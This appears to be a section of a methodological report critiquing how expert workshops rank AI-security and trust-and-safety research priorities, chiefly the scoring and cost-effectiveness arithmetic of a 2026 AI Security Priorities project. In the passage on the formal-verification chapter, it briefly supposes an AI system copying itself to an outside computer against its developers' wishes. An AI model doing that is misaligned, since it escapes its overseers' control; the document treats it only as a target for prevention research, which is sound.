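Many organisers compromise by discussing threats and then defences, as in Oxford. This helps people who aren't engineers contribute. A fraud investigator may have no opinion on model design but can describe how a gang chooses its victims, and an engineer can work from that description. Before the scoring, the organisers can also write the threats down one side of a table and the candidates along the top. An empty row means that the group proposed nothing against that threat.

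### Cards and stories

Google researchers took considerable care over the prompts in five workshops on trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harmful content and behaviour online. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops, which involved 43 participants in total and took place between March 2024 and January 2025. Specialists in child safety met in Dublin, those in scams in Singapore and those in violent extremism in London. The other two workshops, one on election integrity and one on hate and harassment, were held in San Francisco. Each workshop lasted six hours.

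Participants began by describing their own encounters with generative AI on "memorable experience cards", which they then shared. This produced evidence as well as opinions. One child safety specialist recalled first seeing near-photorealistic AI-generated abuse images of a real victim, who was by then an adult. This example points to a specific weakness in existing defences, because platforms find much of this material by matching it against known images, and a newly generated image has no match.

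After a presentation on how generative AI works, participants received "change cards" for listing significant changes that could happen in their field within one or two years, whether or not they involved AI. This wording is sensible because it lets people say when the real obstacle is money or staff. The child safety specialist who recalled the AI-generated images also said that reports had sometimes grown by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stagnated. That might not have come up if the cards had covered only technology.

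Participants then discussed attackers for half an hour. Next, in four of the five workshops, they spent about 15 minutes writing an optimistic story, set two years in the future, in which generative AI reduces harm in their field. The organisers encouraged them to include characters, a plot and conflict, and everyone read their story aloud. The first workshop used a different version of this exercise, with sticky notes. Altogether, the five workshops produced 125 experience cards, 99 change cards and 28 stories.

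Asking counter-terrorism experts for a story about success makes them explain what stopped the attackers. They spend their days on attacks and could probably list ten more without effort. Participants imagined AI helping with investigations, writing persuasive replies to extremist propaganda, supporting victims and sparing human moderators some of the most distressing work. A story can leave out the budget and who would build the system, so somebody has to add those details before a panel can score the idea.

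The prompts also affected what the researchers could learn. Their main finding was that generative AI empowers both attackers and defenders, but participants were unlikely to conclude anything else after spending half an hour on how attackers might use it and an hour on how defenders might succeed with it. Kelley and colleagues acknowledge a possible framing effect but argue that open discussion and the experts' existing opinions offset it. This argument is more convincing for the individual ideas, which came from the participants, than for the balance between attack and defence. The two-year horizon must have had an effect too, since it suits changes to content moderation but would hardly prompt anyone to propose a secure chip that takes several years to design and sell.

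### Mixing professions

The Google researchers held a separate workshop for each field, and each workshop included people from companies, universities and civil society. Other organisers brought different fields together. On 11 February 2025, RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a workshop in Paris alongside the AI Action Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. NTI lists the participants as policymakers, AI developers, biosecurity experts and staff of AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study risks from AI.

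RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop with about 25 participants. They answered questionnaires beforehand, so the organisers had a record of their opinions from before they heard each other's. Three sessions then covered what level of risk should prompt action and what that action should be, a research agenda for reducing the risks, and ways for organisations to work together.

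Participants supported "if-then" frameworks, in which a specific warning sign triggers a response that everyone has agreed in advance. For example, if a model passes a test of its ability to help with a dangerous experiment, the developer restricts access to it. The mixture of participants was worthwhile because such a framework needs biologists to decide which abilities are dangerous, AI developers to judge whether a test can measure them and whether the restriction would work, and policymakers to make sure that somebody carries out the response. Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues (2025), in *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, add that such thresholds can allow timely action even when nobody can fully quantify the risk.

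Much of the rest is less specific. The eight actions participants proposed include strengthening coordination among government agencies, communicating risks clearly, and forming flexible "coalitions of the willing". A funder could turn the call for risk measurement and safe testing environments into a project fairly quickly, but probably no one would oppose clear communication, and it would be hard to tell when it had been achieved. People from different professions may settle on general statements because those are what they have in common, much as the students in the Stasser and Titus experiment settled on the facts they all knew. A facilitator can counter this by asking each profession separately what it would do with a fixed sum of money, and letting the others criticise the answers.

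### From notes to candidates

By the end of the generation stage, the organisers usually have far more notes than anyone could score. Merging them sets the wording and breadth of each candidate, and so determines much of the result, even though it looks like clerical work.

Suppose three people at a workshop write notes about AI agents. One wants every agent to have its own login, so that a company can see which agent did what. Another wants a switch that immediately cuts off a single agent's access. The third proposes an international standard that lets companies recognise each other's agents. The organiser puts all three under the heading "identity and access control for AI agents". The only other candidate is a tool that detects cloned voices on phone calls.

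Twelve participants have one vote each. Five prefer the voice detector, and the other seven prefer ideas about agents: three the logins, two the switch and two the standard. If the notes stay separate, the voice detector wins with five votes to the logins' three. If the three agent notes are merged, agents win by seven to five, even though no participant's preference has changed.

Scoring avoids split votes, but participants can still interpret a broad candidate differently. If they rate importance out of ten, someone who takes the merged candidate to mean all three measures might give it a nine, while someone thinking only of logins gives it a six. The average of 7.5 then doesn't rate any particular project. The problem is worse for tractability, because one company could introduce logins within months, while an international standard might take a decade. Once the list is published, a funder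 can pay for the standard and cite the panel's support, although most of the panel may have been thinking of the switch.

Proposals on the same topic can also deserve very different scores depending on their verbs. The same hurried note could be written up as "Study whether agents need separate logins," a cheap project that is almost certain to produce a result, or as "Require separate logins," which is a law.

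Practitioners of the nominal group technique have rules for merging ideas. *The Nominal Group Technique*, a handout adapted from a 1975 book by Delbecq and colleagues, tells facilitators to record an idea in the person's own words and to let that person decide whether it duplicates another. *Generating a consensus on an undergraduate curriculum for paediatric caries management*, a protocol for a study of dental teaching, allows similar points to be grouped only if all participants agree. Either rule would have given the person who proposed the switch a chance to object. But both are slow, and they become impractical when an organiser merges hundreds of notes after the workshop. Publishing the original notes, without names, beneath each merged candidate would then help readers see what the panel's score might have covered.

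## How did the 2026 AI Security Priorities project rank 68 candidates?

Gekker and colleagues published the results of the AI Security Priorities project in July 2026. They describe their procedure in an appendix, from the first interviews to the choice of chapter authors, and they give the scores of the leading candidates. This is far more than Brundage and colleagues disclosed about the Oxford vote. Readers can check some of the arithmetic and work out details missing from the main text, such as how many people rated the top recommendation.

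### From 30 invitations to 68 candidates

Researchers from Irregular and RAND invited 30 senior experts to be interviewed about the needs of AI security. Five took part: one from the US government, one from the British government, one from industry and two from non-profits. The researchers spoke to each by video for about an hour, taking notes but making no recordings. Two researchers then searched the notes for recurring ideas, which contributed to a list of 60 possible projects. Because the interviews totaled only about five hours, the researchers probably supplied many of the projects themselves.

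Fourteen unpaid participants attended the workshop. Seven came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. Eight specialised in cybersecurity and AI, three in AI policy and national security, and three in both. They had received the 60 projects in advance and began by brainstorming more in mixed groups. The organisers then added the new ideas to the original 60 and removed duplicates, which left 68 candidates.

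A net gain of eight ideas seems small for 14 specialists. The first list may already have been thorough, or the participants, having just read 60 ideas, may well have proposed variations on them, which organisers tend to remove as duplicates. Gekker and colleagues don't report how many ideas the participants proposed, so it is hard to tell which happened. Either way, most of the ideas the panel ranked were on the list before it met.

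The organisers recruited mainly through their professional networks, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the sample. AI security is a small field in which the same people appear repeatedly. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025), published in June 2025, also made recommendations developed with the help of a workshop. Nichols and Nevo co-authored the 2026 agenda too, and its chapter on managing the risks of AI agents cites their earlier report. Agreement between the two documents is therefore weak evidence of a wider consensus.

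### How much a top mark counts

Participants independently rated the candidates' importance from 1 to 5, then discussed their reasons in small groups. The appendix mentions no second round of ratings, so participants apparently could not change their scores after the discussion.

The researchers then converted the ratings to a different scale:

| Participant's rating | Converted value |
|---|---|
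| 1 | –10 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |

They based these values on the scoring guide's description of each rating. The appendix does not include the guide, but the –10 implies that a rating of 1 meant the project would do harm.

A conversion of this kind is useful because the best projects may be many times more valuable than merely good ones. In an ordinary average, a 5 counts for only a quarter more than a 4. On the converted scale, it counts as much as ten 4s or a hundred 3s. A candidate's importance score is the average of its converted ratings. Gekker and colleagues list the conversion among their limitations because it may amplify extreme opinions.

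The candidate with the highest importance score was a national deterrence strategy, in which the US government would make clear how it would respond if another country stole or sabotaged American AI. It scored 46.89. Participants were allowed to skip candidates, and only one set of votes from a panel of 14 produces that average: four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and one 2. The calculation is

(4 × 100 + 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 9 = 422 / 9 = 46.89

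Only nine of the 14 participants rated the project's most important recommendation. Four of them gave it the top mark, which accounted for 400 of its 422 points. The appendix does not explain why the other five participants abstained. Some may have felt unqualified to judge a foreign policy question.

The nine also disagreed more than usual about the deterrence strategy. Gekker and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a rating and the average. On the original scale from 1 to 5, it ranged from 0.50 to 1.34 across the 68 candidates and averaged 0.89. For the deterrence strategy it was 1.12, the third-highest among the 20 candidates whose scores are public. Of those 20, participants agreed most about confidential computing (0.52), which protects a model and its data inside secure hardware even while the computer is processing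 them.

The ranking tables in the appendix show disagreement only as shades of pink. Gekker and colleagues chose shading because standard deviations on the converted scale are misleading. If seven people rate a project 4 and three rate it 5, they nearly agree, but the converted ratings have a standard deviation of 43.5. This is a fair point, and another table in the appendix gives the numbers. But the two top-ten lists near the front of the paper, which are the lists most people will read, don't show disagreement.

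### Effort and existing work

Seven other experts, out of about 20 invited, rated how much effort each project would take. Some had been unable to attend the workshop. Each gave their ratings during a one-hour video call with a facilitator, who could explain the criteria but was not supposed to offer opinions. Effort included money, organisational complexity, the need for coordination and the difficulty of carrying out the project.

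Using different people to rate feasibility was sensible, because a participant who has just argued that a project is vital may underestimate how hard it would be. Confidential scores also made it easier for an expert to rate a popular idea as impractical.

Two researchers then counted the existing efforts on each candidate. They searched separately through academic papers, government and think-tank reports, company blogs, conference proceedings and code repositories from roughly the previous five years. They counted an effort only if it was aimed specifically at the candidate and was large enough to make substantial progress on it. They excluded student projects, hackathon demonstrations and purely conceptual papers. After searching, they compared their results and settled any disagreements.

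The researchers also asked people informally about work that was not public. Any project they still missed matters most in a field that looks empty, because of how they used the count.

### The cost-effectiveness formula

The researchers combined the three measures as follows:

CE = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

CE is the cost-effectiveness score. A project with an importance of 40 and an effort of 10 scores 40 / (10 × 1) = 4 if nobody is working on it, 2 if there is one existing effort, and 1 if there are three.

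The "+1" stands for the new project a reader might start. Gekker and colleagues had no information about how capable each existing team was, so they assumed that all the teams, including the new one, would contribute equally. If three teams already exist, the new team can expect credit for a quarter of the total value. The "+1" also prevents a division by zero where no efforts exist.

Equal shares are a reasonable default, but they suit some candidates better than others. The formula applies the same discount to a second team looking for flaws in AI-written code as to a second standard taxonomy of AI security. The second team will probably find different flaws from the first, but a second taxonomy might do more harm than good, because the purpose of a standard is for everybody to use the same one.

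The ranking also has no separate term for the chance of success. The Oxford group voted on whether measures were tractable as well as useful, whereas this ranking counts tractability only as part of effort. That works for a project that is sure to succeed with enough work, but less well for a hardware device to protect models from the most capable governments, which might take years of effort and still fail.

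The most serious gap in the appendix is the effort scale. Gekker and colleagues don't publish the rubric the seven experts scored against, the average effort ratings, or the counts of existing efforts. Dividing a candidate's importance by its cost-effectiveness recovers only the product of its average effort rating and its count of existing efforts.

The results suggest that effort ratings also went above 5. One candidate, a set of frameworks for controlling what AI agents may do, has an importance of 46.00 and a cost-effectiveness of 0.03. Allowing for rounding, its effort rating multiplied by one more than its number of existing efforts must be at least 1,300. If effort had run from 1 to 5, the researchers would have had to find more than 250 substantial existing efforts in an area described in its own chapter as "relatively nascent". It is much more likely that effort ratings reached the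 hundreds or more.

This matters because effort then dominates the result. Among the 20 candidates with published scores, the highest importance is about five times the lowest, but the largest denominator in the formula is more than 400 times the smallest. Gekker and colleagues state that the count of existing efforts had the least influence of the three measures. The cost-effectiveness ranking therefore mostly reflects how easy seven people thought the projects looked, on a scale that nobody outside the project can examine.

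### Two very different top tens

These are the ten highest-scoring candidates on each measure, before the researchers merged any of them:

| Rank | Importance | Score | Cost-effectiveness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | 46.89 | AI security resource hub | 2.29 |
| 2 | Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | Assessment and auditing of AI companies and systems | 1.74 |
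| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | 46.00 | Specifications for elite red teaming | 1.27 |
| 4 | Confidential computing | 42.73 | Incident response recommendations | 1.00 |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | 41.00 | Risk management framework for AI agents | 0.84 |
| 6 | Public-private partnerships | 38.50 | Modelling threats from AI that attacks its host | 0.65 |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | Protocols for reporting incidents | 0.59 |
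| 8 | Assessment and auditing of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | AI security standards | 0.54 |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for model weights | 35.54 | Analysis of how AI-enabled cyberattacks could affect society | 0.53 |
| 10 | Provable prevention of dangerous actions by AI | 35.20 | Standard taxonomy | 0.51 |

Only one candidate, the assessment and auditing of AI companies and systems, is in both columns. *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, Irregular's announcement of the paper, explains that the cost-effective projects are mostly shared tools and basic practices that the field lacks, while the important ones tend to need governments, large institutions or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out.

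The resource hub, a proposed public collection of security tools, guidance and training materials, is the extreme case. It ranked first on cost-effectiveness, although its importance score of 8.75 was the lowest of the 20 published. The chapter on the hub suggests that one person or a small team could start it. The average and standard deviation again fit only one set of votes: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and one 1. Nine of the 12 people who rated the hub therefore gave it a 2 or a 3, and a single participant supplied 100 of its 105 points. The hub ranked first because of that participant's vote and a very low effort rating, which shows how sensitive these scores can be.

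The hub's cost-effectiveness is about 13 times that of the deterrence strategy, but even if the scores are right, further spending on the same idea is worth much less once one hub exists. A small foundation or a part-time volunteer could use the cost-effectiveness list more or less as it stands. A government department, which can afford projects on the scale of the importance list, would need to know how much money each project could use effectively.

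The deterrence strategy ranked first for importance, but only senior US officials could adopt it, so it is of little direct use to a funder outside the United States. Gekker and colleagues suggest that think tanks do preparatory research on which responses would be proportionate and what existing law allows.

### From twenty places to eighteen chapters

The two top tens shared one candidate, so together they contained 19. The researchers thought three of these were too similar to treat separately and merged them into one area called information and incident sharing, leaving 17. They then added the candidate ranked eleventh on cost-effectiveness, government background checks for staff in sensitive jobs at AI companies, to reach 18.

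The appendix instead starts with 18 candidates because it counts two as appearing in both top tens, the second being the risk management framework for agents. But a few lines later it ranks that framework eleventh on importance, consistent with the scores. The final number is correct only if the count starts at 19.

The merger had a larger effect than this slip. These are the three candidates that went into it:

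| Candidate | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Government sharing of threat intelligence with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Organisations for sharing information and incidents | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Protocols for reporting incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The merged information-sharing area ranks second on importance and sixth on cost-effectiveness in the published lists, but the importance rank comes from intelligence sharing and the cost-effectiveness rank from reporting protocols. None of the three merged candidates was in both top tens. If the researchers had averaged the three candidates' scores, the merged area would have had a cost-effectiveness of 0.27 and missed the cost-effectiveness list. A reader who sees information sharing listed as both important and cost-effective might reasonably fund an intelligence-sharing scheme, which the experts considered important but very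 hard.

The opposite happened to assessment and auditing. It was the only candidate in both top tens, and it ranked second on cost-effectiveness, but the published cost-effectiveness list omits it and moves everything below it up a place. A note in the appendix acknowledges the omission and refers to the account of how the team chose the areas, but that account gives no reason for it. Perhaps the researchers wanted ten entries in each list without reducing the number of chapters. A funder who reads only the cost-effectiveness list will miss what is arguably the project's strongest result.

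The other 48 candidates have disappeared, much as the rejected measures did in Oxford. The paper gives neither their names nor their individual scores.

### Who wrote the proposals

The organisers chose the chapter authors for their publications and experience, and screened them for conflicts of interest. Each chapter was to be two or three pages long and follow a standard outline covering what the area is, why it matters, which projects to pursue and what would make them succeed. Researchers from Irregular and RAND co-wrote some chapters and reviewed all of them.

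Only some chapters stay close to what the panel scored. The candidate ranked tenth on importance was research into provable ways to stop an AI system from taking specific actions against its developers' wishes, such as copying itself to an outside computer. Its chapter, now called "Establish formal verification of security properties", stays on that topic when it proposes a proven limit on how much data an agent can send out. But it also proposes tools to check that software rewritten by an AI still behaves like the original. These tools may be a good idea, and the chapter gives sound reasons for them, but no panel member rated them.

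### Conflicts of interest

Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular and another company, Watertight AI, sell services that the recommendations favour. Irregular, for example, tests the security of AI systems. Companies like it would have more work if regulators or customers began to demand tests based on the recommended red-teaming specifications and auditing protocols.

RAND's answer was to show these disclosures to the independent reviewers whom it asked about commercial influence.

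*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of whether disclosing conflicts of interest changes reviewers' judgements. The trial involved 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts at a medical journal. Some reviewers of each manuscript saw the authors' declarations of interest and others didn't. Those who saw them gave an average quality rating of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. Even when authors had declared a conflict, the reviewers who knew about it were no harsher. Most reviewers nonetheless believed they could correct for a conflict if they knew about it.

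Michael Callaham, the journal's editor-in-chief and a co-author of the trial, told Carnegie Mellon University that even experienced reviewers usually can't describe a specific way of doing so. RAND's procedure was better in this respect because its reviewers had a definite question to answer. A self-serving recommendation in a policy paper may also be easier to spot than a subtle bias in a clinical study.

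Before there was a draft, staff of Irregular and RAND chose whom to invite, compiled most of the candidates, worded them, and decided which existing efforts were large enough to count. Any of these choices could unintentionally favour a type of service in a way that readers of the text couldn't detect. Reviewers of a draft can catch a chapter that exaggerates a threat, or a specification that only one company could meet, but they can do much less about these earlier decisions.

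The published results don't look like an attempt to promote Irregular. Someone trying to do that would hardly have removed auditing, which ranked second, from the cost-effectiveness list. Removing it moved red-teaming specifications up from third to second, but an auditing company would surely have preferred to keep both.

Other organisations besides Irregular and Watertight AI had something at stake. Half the workshop participants worked in industry, and according to Irregular's announcement, experts from leading AI developers were among those who informed the paper. Three of the six candidates with the highest importance scores would have the US government help such companies by deterring thieves, supplying intelligence or sharing the cost of security. RAND also has an interest. The chapter on public-private partnerships names it as an example of a neutral third party that could bring government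 and industry together to write standards, and several chapters build on RAND's scale of security levels.

Few people know this field well without working in it, so excluding everyone with a stake in the results would have left a very small panel. A more practical remedy would be to publish all 68 candidates with their ratings, the effort rubric and the count of existing efforts. Outsiders could then check whether the candidates that benefit Irregular, RAND or the AI companies received unusually low effort ratings or counts of existing efforts.

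## Would a different scoring rule give a different ranking?

Gekker and colleagues did not publish the votes behind their importance scores, but readers can work out many of them, as with the nine ratings of the deterrence strategy. The published average and the standard deviation on the converted scale (–10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 points for ratings of 1 to 5) limit the possible combinations of ratings. With a panel of no more than 14, only one combination fits each of the five candidates with the highest importance scores. The tallies below are reconstructed, and neither they nor the scores recalculated from them appear in the project's paper.

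| Candidate | 5s | 4s | 3s | 2s | Published importance | Plain average (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 46.89 | 4.00 |
| Threat-intelligence sharing | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 46.75 | 4.33 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 46.00 | 4.25 |
| Confidential computing | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 42.73 | 4.36 |
| Secure code generation | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 41.00 | 4.09 |

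The paper also gives standard deviations on the original 1–5 scale, which fit less well. They match for deterrence and agent permissions, but the published figures for the other three are slightly too high (for example, 0.99 instead of 0.94 for secure code). Leaving out one rating of 4 from each of those three would make them match, so the two sets of figures may come from slightly different versions of the data.

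Ranked by plain average, the deterrence strategy drops from first to last of the five. The same reconstruction works for the other 15 candidates with published scores. Of all 20, six have a higher plain average than deterrence, and three tie with it.

### How much is a 5 worth?

The published order is sensitive to the 100 points that a 5 earns. If a 5 earned 90 points and the other values stayed the same, threat-intelligence sharing would rank first, with 42.58 to deterrence's 42.44. The two change places when a 5 earns 95 points. If a 5 earned less than about 24 points, confidential computing would rank first.

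The importance ranking is almost a ranking by share of 5s, the top rating. Among the 20 published candidates, none scores higher than a candidate with a larger share of 5s, so the lower ratings only separate candidates whose shares are equal. The scale may also have kept some popular ideas off the agenda. A candidate with three 5s and nine 4s would have an importance of 32.50, too low for the top ten, although its plain average of 4.25 would be higher than the deterrence strategy's.

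There is still a good argument for the stretched scale. Suppose two experts give one project a 5 and two others give it a 3, while all four give a second project a 4. The plain averages are equal. But if scores of 3, 4 and 5 stand for benefits of 1, 10 and 100, and each expert is equally likely to be right, the first project has an expected value of 50.5 and the second only 10. A funder hoping for a few big successes should therefore prefer the stretched scale, because plain averages would hide this difference.

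The argument depends on what the participants meant by a 5. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) asked more than 1,100 people in Britain and the United States to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, then to move sliders to show how far apart they thought the numbers were. The researchers measured unevenness from 0 (all gaps equal) to 1 (the whole range in a single gap). The average was 0.17 after they excluded people who failed checks and corrected for lazy use of the sliders. The 2026 conversion scores about 0.76 on the same measure.

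This doesn't show that the conversion is wrong. Life satisfaction is a different subject, and the workshop participants had a guide describing each rating. If the guide defined a 5 as something like "ten times as valuable as a 4", the conversion follows directly. If it used words such as "very important" and "critical", participants could have spaced the ratings much more evenly. Readers can't tell which is closer to the truth without seeing the guide.

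Some comparisons hold under any scoring rule that gives more points to higher ratings. One candidate cannot fall behind another if it has at least as large a share of 5s, of ratings of 4 or above, and so on down the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur use a more general version of this test for survey results. Among the five leading candidates, four of the ten pairs meet this condition. Threat-intelligence sharing ranks above both agent permissions and secure code generation, and agent permissions and confidential computing each rank above secure code generation.

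Every comparison with the deterrence strategy fails the test. The strategy has the largest share of 5s (44 per cent) but the smallest share of 4s and 5s combined (67 per cent), so it could rank first or last depending on the scoring rule.

### One vote and five blanks

With so few ratings, one person can change the ranking. If one of the seven people who gave confidential computing a 4 had given it a 5, its score would have risen from 42.73 to 50.91, putting it first. The same change would have put any of the others in the top five first, and even organisations for sharing information and incidents, which ranked seventh. If one of the four people who gave deterrence a 5 had given it a 4, deterrence would have fallen to seventh.

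Missing ratings also make the ranking less certain. Gekker and colleagues left them out of the averages, which in effect assumes that the people who skipped a candidate would have rated it like those who didn't. The five who skipped the deterrence strategy may have thought it was a bad idea that they weren't qualified to criticise, or they may have run out of time.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, describe a cautious way to handle such gaps when ranking grant proposals. A funder fills in every missing score with the lowest possible value, then with the highest, and treats the results as the two ends of a range. If two ranges overlap, the funder doesn't have enough evidence to say which proposal is better. This is what happens to the top five, assuming that all 14 participants could have rated each one:

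| Candidate | Ratings missing | If all were 1s | If all were 4s | If all were 5s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National deterrence strategy | 5 | 26.6 | 33.7 | 65.9 |
| Threat-intelligence sharing | 2 | 38.6 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Permission frameworks for AI agents | 2 | 38.0 | 40.9 | 53.7 |
| Confidential computing | 3 | 31.4 | 35.7 | 55.0 |
| Secure code generation | 3 | 30.1 | 34.4 | 53.6 |

All five ranges overlap. Their extremes are unlikely, since they require everyone who skipped a candidate to have held the same strong opinion. But the middle column is quite realistic, and the deterrence strategy is last in that column.

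A larger panel would make the ranking more stable. In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Yoshida, Rudan and Cousens (2016) drew 1,000 random samples for each panel size from the answers of 91 experts who had scored 205 ideas for research on newborn health. The top 20 from a typical sample of 15 experts included 12 of the full panel's top 20. With 55 experts the overlap rose to 15, and adding more made little further difference. A random choice of 20 ideas would share about two with the full panel's list.

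A panel of 14 can find many of the ideas a larger panel would choose, but it will probably miss several. The 2026 ranking may be less stable than the health figures suggest. The health experts answered "yes", "no" or "not sure" (1, 0 or 0.5) to five questions about each idea, so no answer could count ten times as much as the next-highest answer.

### What decides the cost-effectiveness order?

The denominator of the cost-effectiveness formula is effort multiplied by one more than the number of existing efforts. It varies far more than importance does, from about 3.8 for the resource hub to about 2,000 for confidential computing.

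The importance ratings matter little here. If every candidate had the same importance and only the denominator determined rank, the order within the list would change, but the same 11 of the 20 would still take the first 11 places. The remaining 48 might behave differently, since the 20 were not chosen at random but had to rank near the top of one list or the other. The stretched scale helps somewhat in this part of the calculation. With plain averages, the highest importance score would be only about 1.6 times the lowest, so the denominator would decide nearly everything.

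One rating can still matter at the extremes. If the only participant who gave the resource hub a 5 had given it a 4, its importance would have been 1.25 instead of 8.75. Its cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have missed the agenda.

Without the counts, outsiders can't directly test Gekker and colleagues' statement that existing efforts had the least influence, but they can work out what it implies. The denominators differ by a factor of roughly 500. If the term for existing efforts varied less than importance does, so by a factor of five at most, then the effort ratings must have varied by a factor of about 100, which is possible only on a stretched effort scale.

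Even if the counts matter little on average, they can change one candidate's rank. Suppose the researchers had found no existing resource hub but had overlooked one. The hub's correct score would be half the published one, about 1.15, and it would fall to third. If they had found nine existing efforts and overlooked a tenth, the correct score would be only 9 per cent lower.

The assumption that value divides equally among efforts is harder to defend. An equal share measures the average contribution per team, but the paper calls it a counterfactual adjustment, which suggests that it measures the difference an extra team would make. If four teams together produce a fixed benefit, each is credited with a quarter of it, even though the fourth may have added nothing.

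A simple model shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that each team has a probability p of solving a problem, independently of the others, and that one solution is enough. A new team makes a difference only if it succeeds and all n existing teams fail, which has a probability of

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

When three teams already work on a problem, the paper's formula cuts the value of a new team to a quarter. In this model, by contrast, a new team keeps 73 per cent of its value if each team's chance of success is low (p = 0.1), because the others will probably fail. If the job is easy (p = 0.9), it keeps only 0.1 per cent. The published formula therefore undervalues difficult research that already has several teams, possibly including tamper-proof hardware, and overvalues another guide or checklist that someone would have written anyway.

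Having one group rate importance and another rate effort creates a different problem. The separation prevents enthusiasts from underestimating the work, but the two groups may imagine projects of different sizes. Suppose the narrow version of a project has an importance of 10 and an effort of 5, and the broad version has an importance of 100 and an effort of 200. With no existing efforts, the narrow version scores 2 and the broad version scores 0.5. If the first group rates the broad version and the second rates the narrow one, the score is 20. If they do the reverse, it is 0.05. A short written description of each candidate, with a rough budget and an intended result, would prevent most of these mismatches.

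### Broad and narrow candidates

Although scoring avoids split votes, the breadth of the candidates still affects the ranking.

Similar candidates can take several places on a list of fixed length. Intelligence sharing, public-private partnerships and background checks, three of the 20 published candidates, were originally headed "Governmental support for the security of AI labs". Intelligence sharing ranked second for importance and public-private partnerships ranked sixth. If the organisers had combined all three candidates, and the panel had given the combination the average of their three scores, 36.48, it would have ranked seventh, and the risk management framework for AI agents would have moved into the top ten.

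The cost-effectiveness formula also favors splitting a candidate into parts. For example, a candidate with an importance of 40, an effort of 20 and seven existing efforts would score 40 / (20 × 8) = 0.25. If it were split into two halves, each with an importance of 20 and an effort of 10, and four of the existing efforts belonged to one half and three to the other, the halves would score 20 / (10 × 5) = 0.40 and 20 / (10 × 4) = 0.50. The work is the same, but each half scores higher because it has fewer competitors.

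In practice the gain could be larger, because people rarely halve their ratings when a topic is split in two. In experiments on weighting objectives, people gave an objective more total weight when it was split into detailed parts. An organiser could favour a topic deliberately by describing it in smaller pieces, or unintentionally by taking more detailed notes on a familiar subject.

### Votes, averages and medians

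The Oxford organisers held a vote and did not publish the totals, so the 2026 tallies provide a better way to compare rules. Applied to the same ratings of the top five, common rules produce several different winners:

| Rule | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Average on the converted scale | Deterrence | Secure code |
| Plain average | Confidential computing | Deterrence |
| Share of raters giving a 4 or 5 | Confidential computing | Deterrence |
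| Share of raters giving a 5 | Deterrence | Confidential computing and secure code (tied) |
| Number of 5s | Intelligence sharing and agent permissions (tied) | The other three (tied) |
| Median rating | All five tied | All five tied |

A vote in which people may support any number of candidates is close to the third rule, if they support everything they would rate 4 or higher. It favours ideas that hardly anyone objects to. Allowing votes for only a few favourites is closer to counting 5s. This favours ideas with keen supporters, but a candidate that several people feel unqualified to judge will lose votes. One advantage of limited votes over ratings is that participants have to choose between candidates, whereas a generous rater can give everything a 5.

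The median is the middle rating when all the ratings are in order. Stretching the scale cannot change how candidates rank by median, at least when there is a single middle rating, and one extreme vote rarely moves the median. But it separates candidates poorly on a five-point scale. Sixteen of the 20 published candidates have a median of 4, and the other four have a median of 3. One way to break ties is to compare the share of ratings above the median with the share below it. If the share above is larger, it counts in the candidate's favour. For the top five, this puts deterrence first again. Threat-intelligence sharing and agent permissions tie for second place, and confidential computing and secure code generation tie for fourth. Settling each of those ties in favour of the candidate with the smaller share of ratings below 4 gives the published order. So a defender of the 2026 ranking could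 reach this order without claiming that a 5 is worth 100 points, but only by choosing a tie-break that again rewards top marks.

The best rule depends on the reader. A funder who can afford one bold project might reasonably use the share of 5s. An agency that needs support from several departments should care more about the share of 4s and 5s.

### What organisers should publish

Publishing the tally for every candidate, including how many people skipped it, would be most useful because readers could then apply their own values. This takes only one line per candidate. The effort ratings should be published in the same way, along with both scoring guides.

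Organisers should also publish a range for each score. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, which used the same method as the newborn health exercise with 42 scorers, reports 95 per cent confidence intervals and a measure of agreement for its research ideas. For a panel of 14, two simpler checks would be enough: filling in the missing ratings as above, and recalculating the ranking with each participant removed in turn. Only the organisers can do the second check, because it requires knowing which ratings came from the same person. They can still publish each candidate's highest and lowest rank without revealing any ballots.

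Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested a better-known security formula in this way. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates software flaws from 0 to 10, using an equation that many practitioners found hard to justify. Twelve of the experts who maintain the system compared 66 common types of flaw directly. The researchers combined these judgements and, among the sets of scores consistent with them, found the one closest to the equation's. The equation's scores differed from that set by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Leaving out any one expert hardly changed the average difference.

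The test shows that the equation reflects what the experts think, but the experts could still be wrong. Organisers of an AI security workshop could easily run a similar test by asking each participant how many successful projects they had rated 4 would be worth as much as one they had rated 5. If most answered "about ten", the conversion would have the support it currently lacks.

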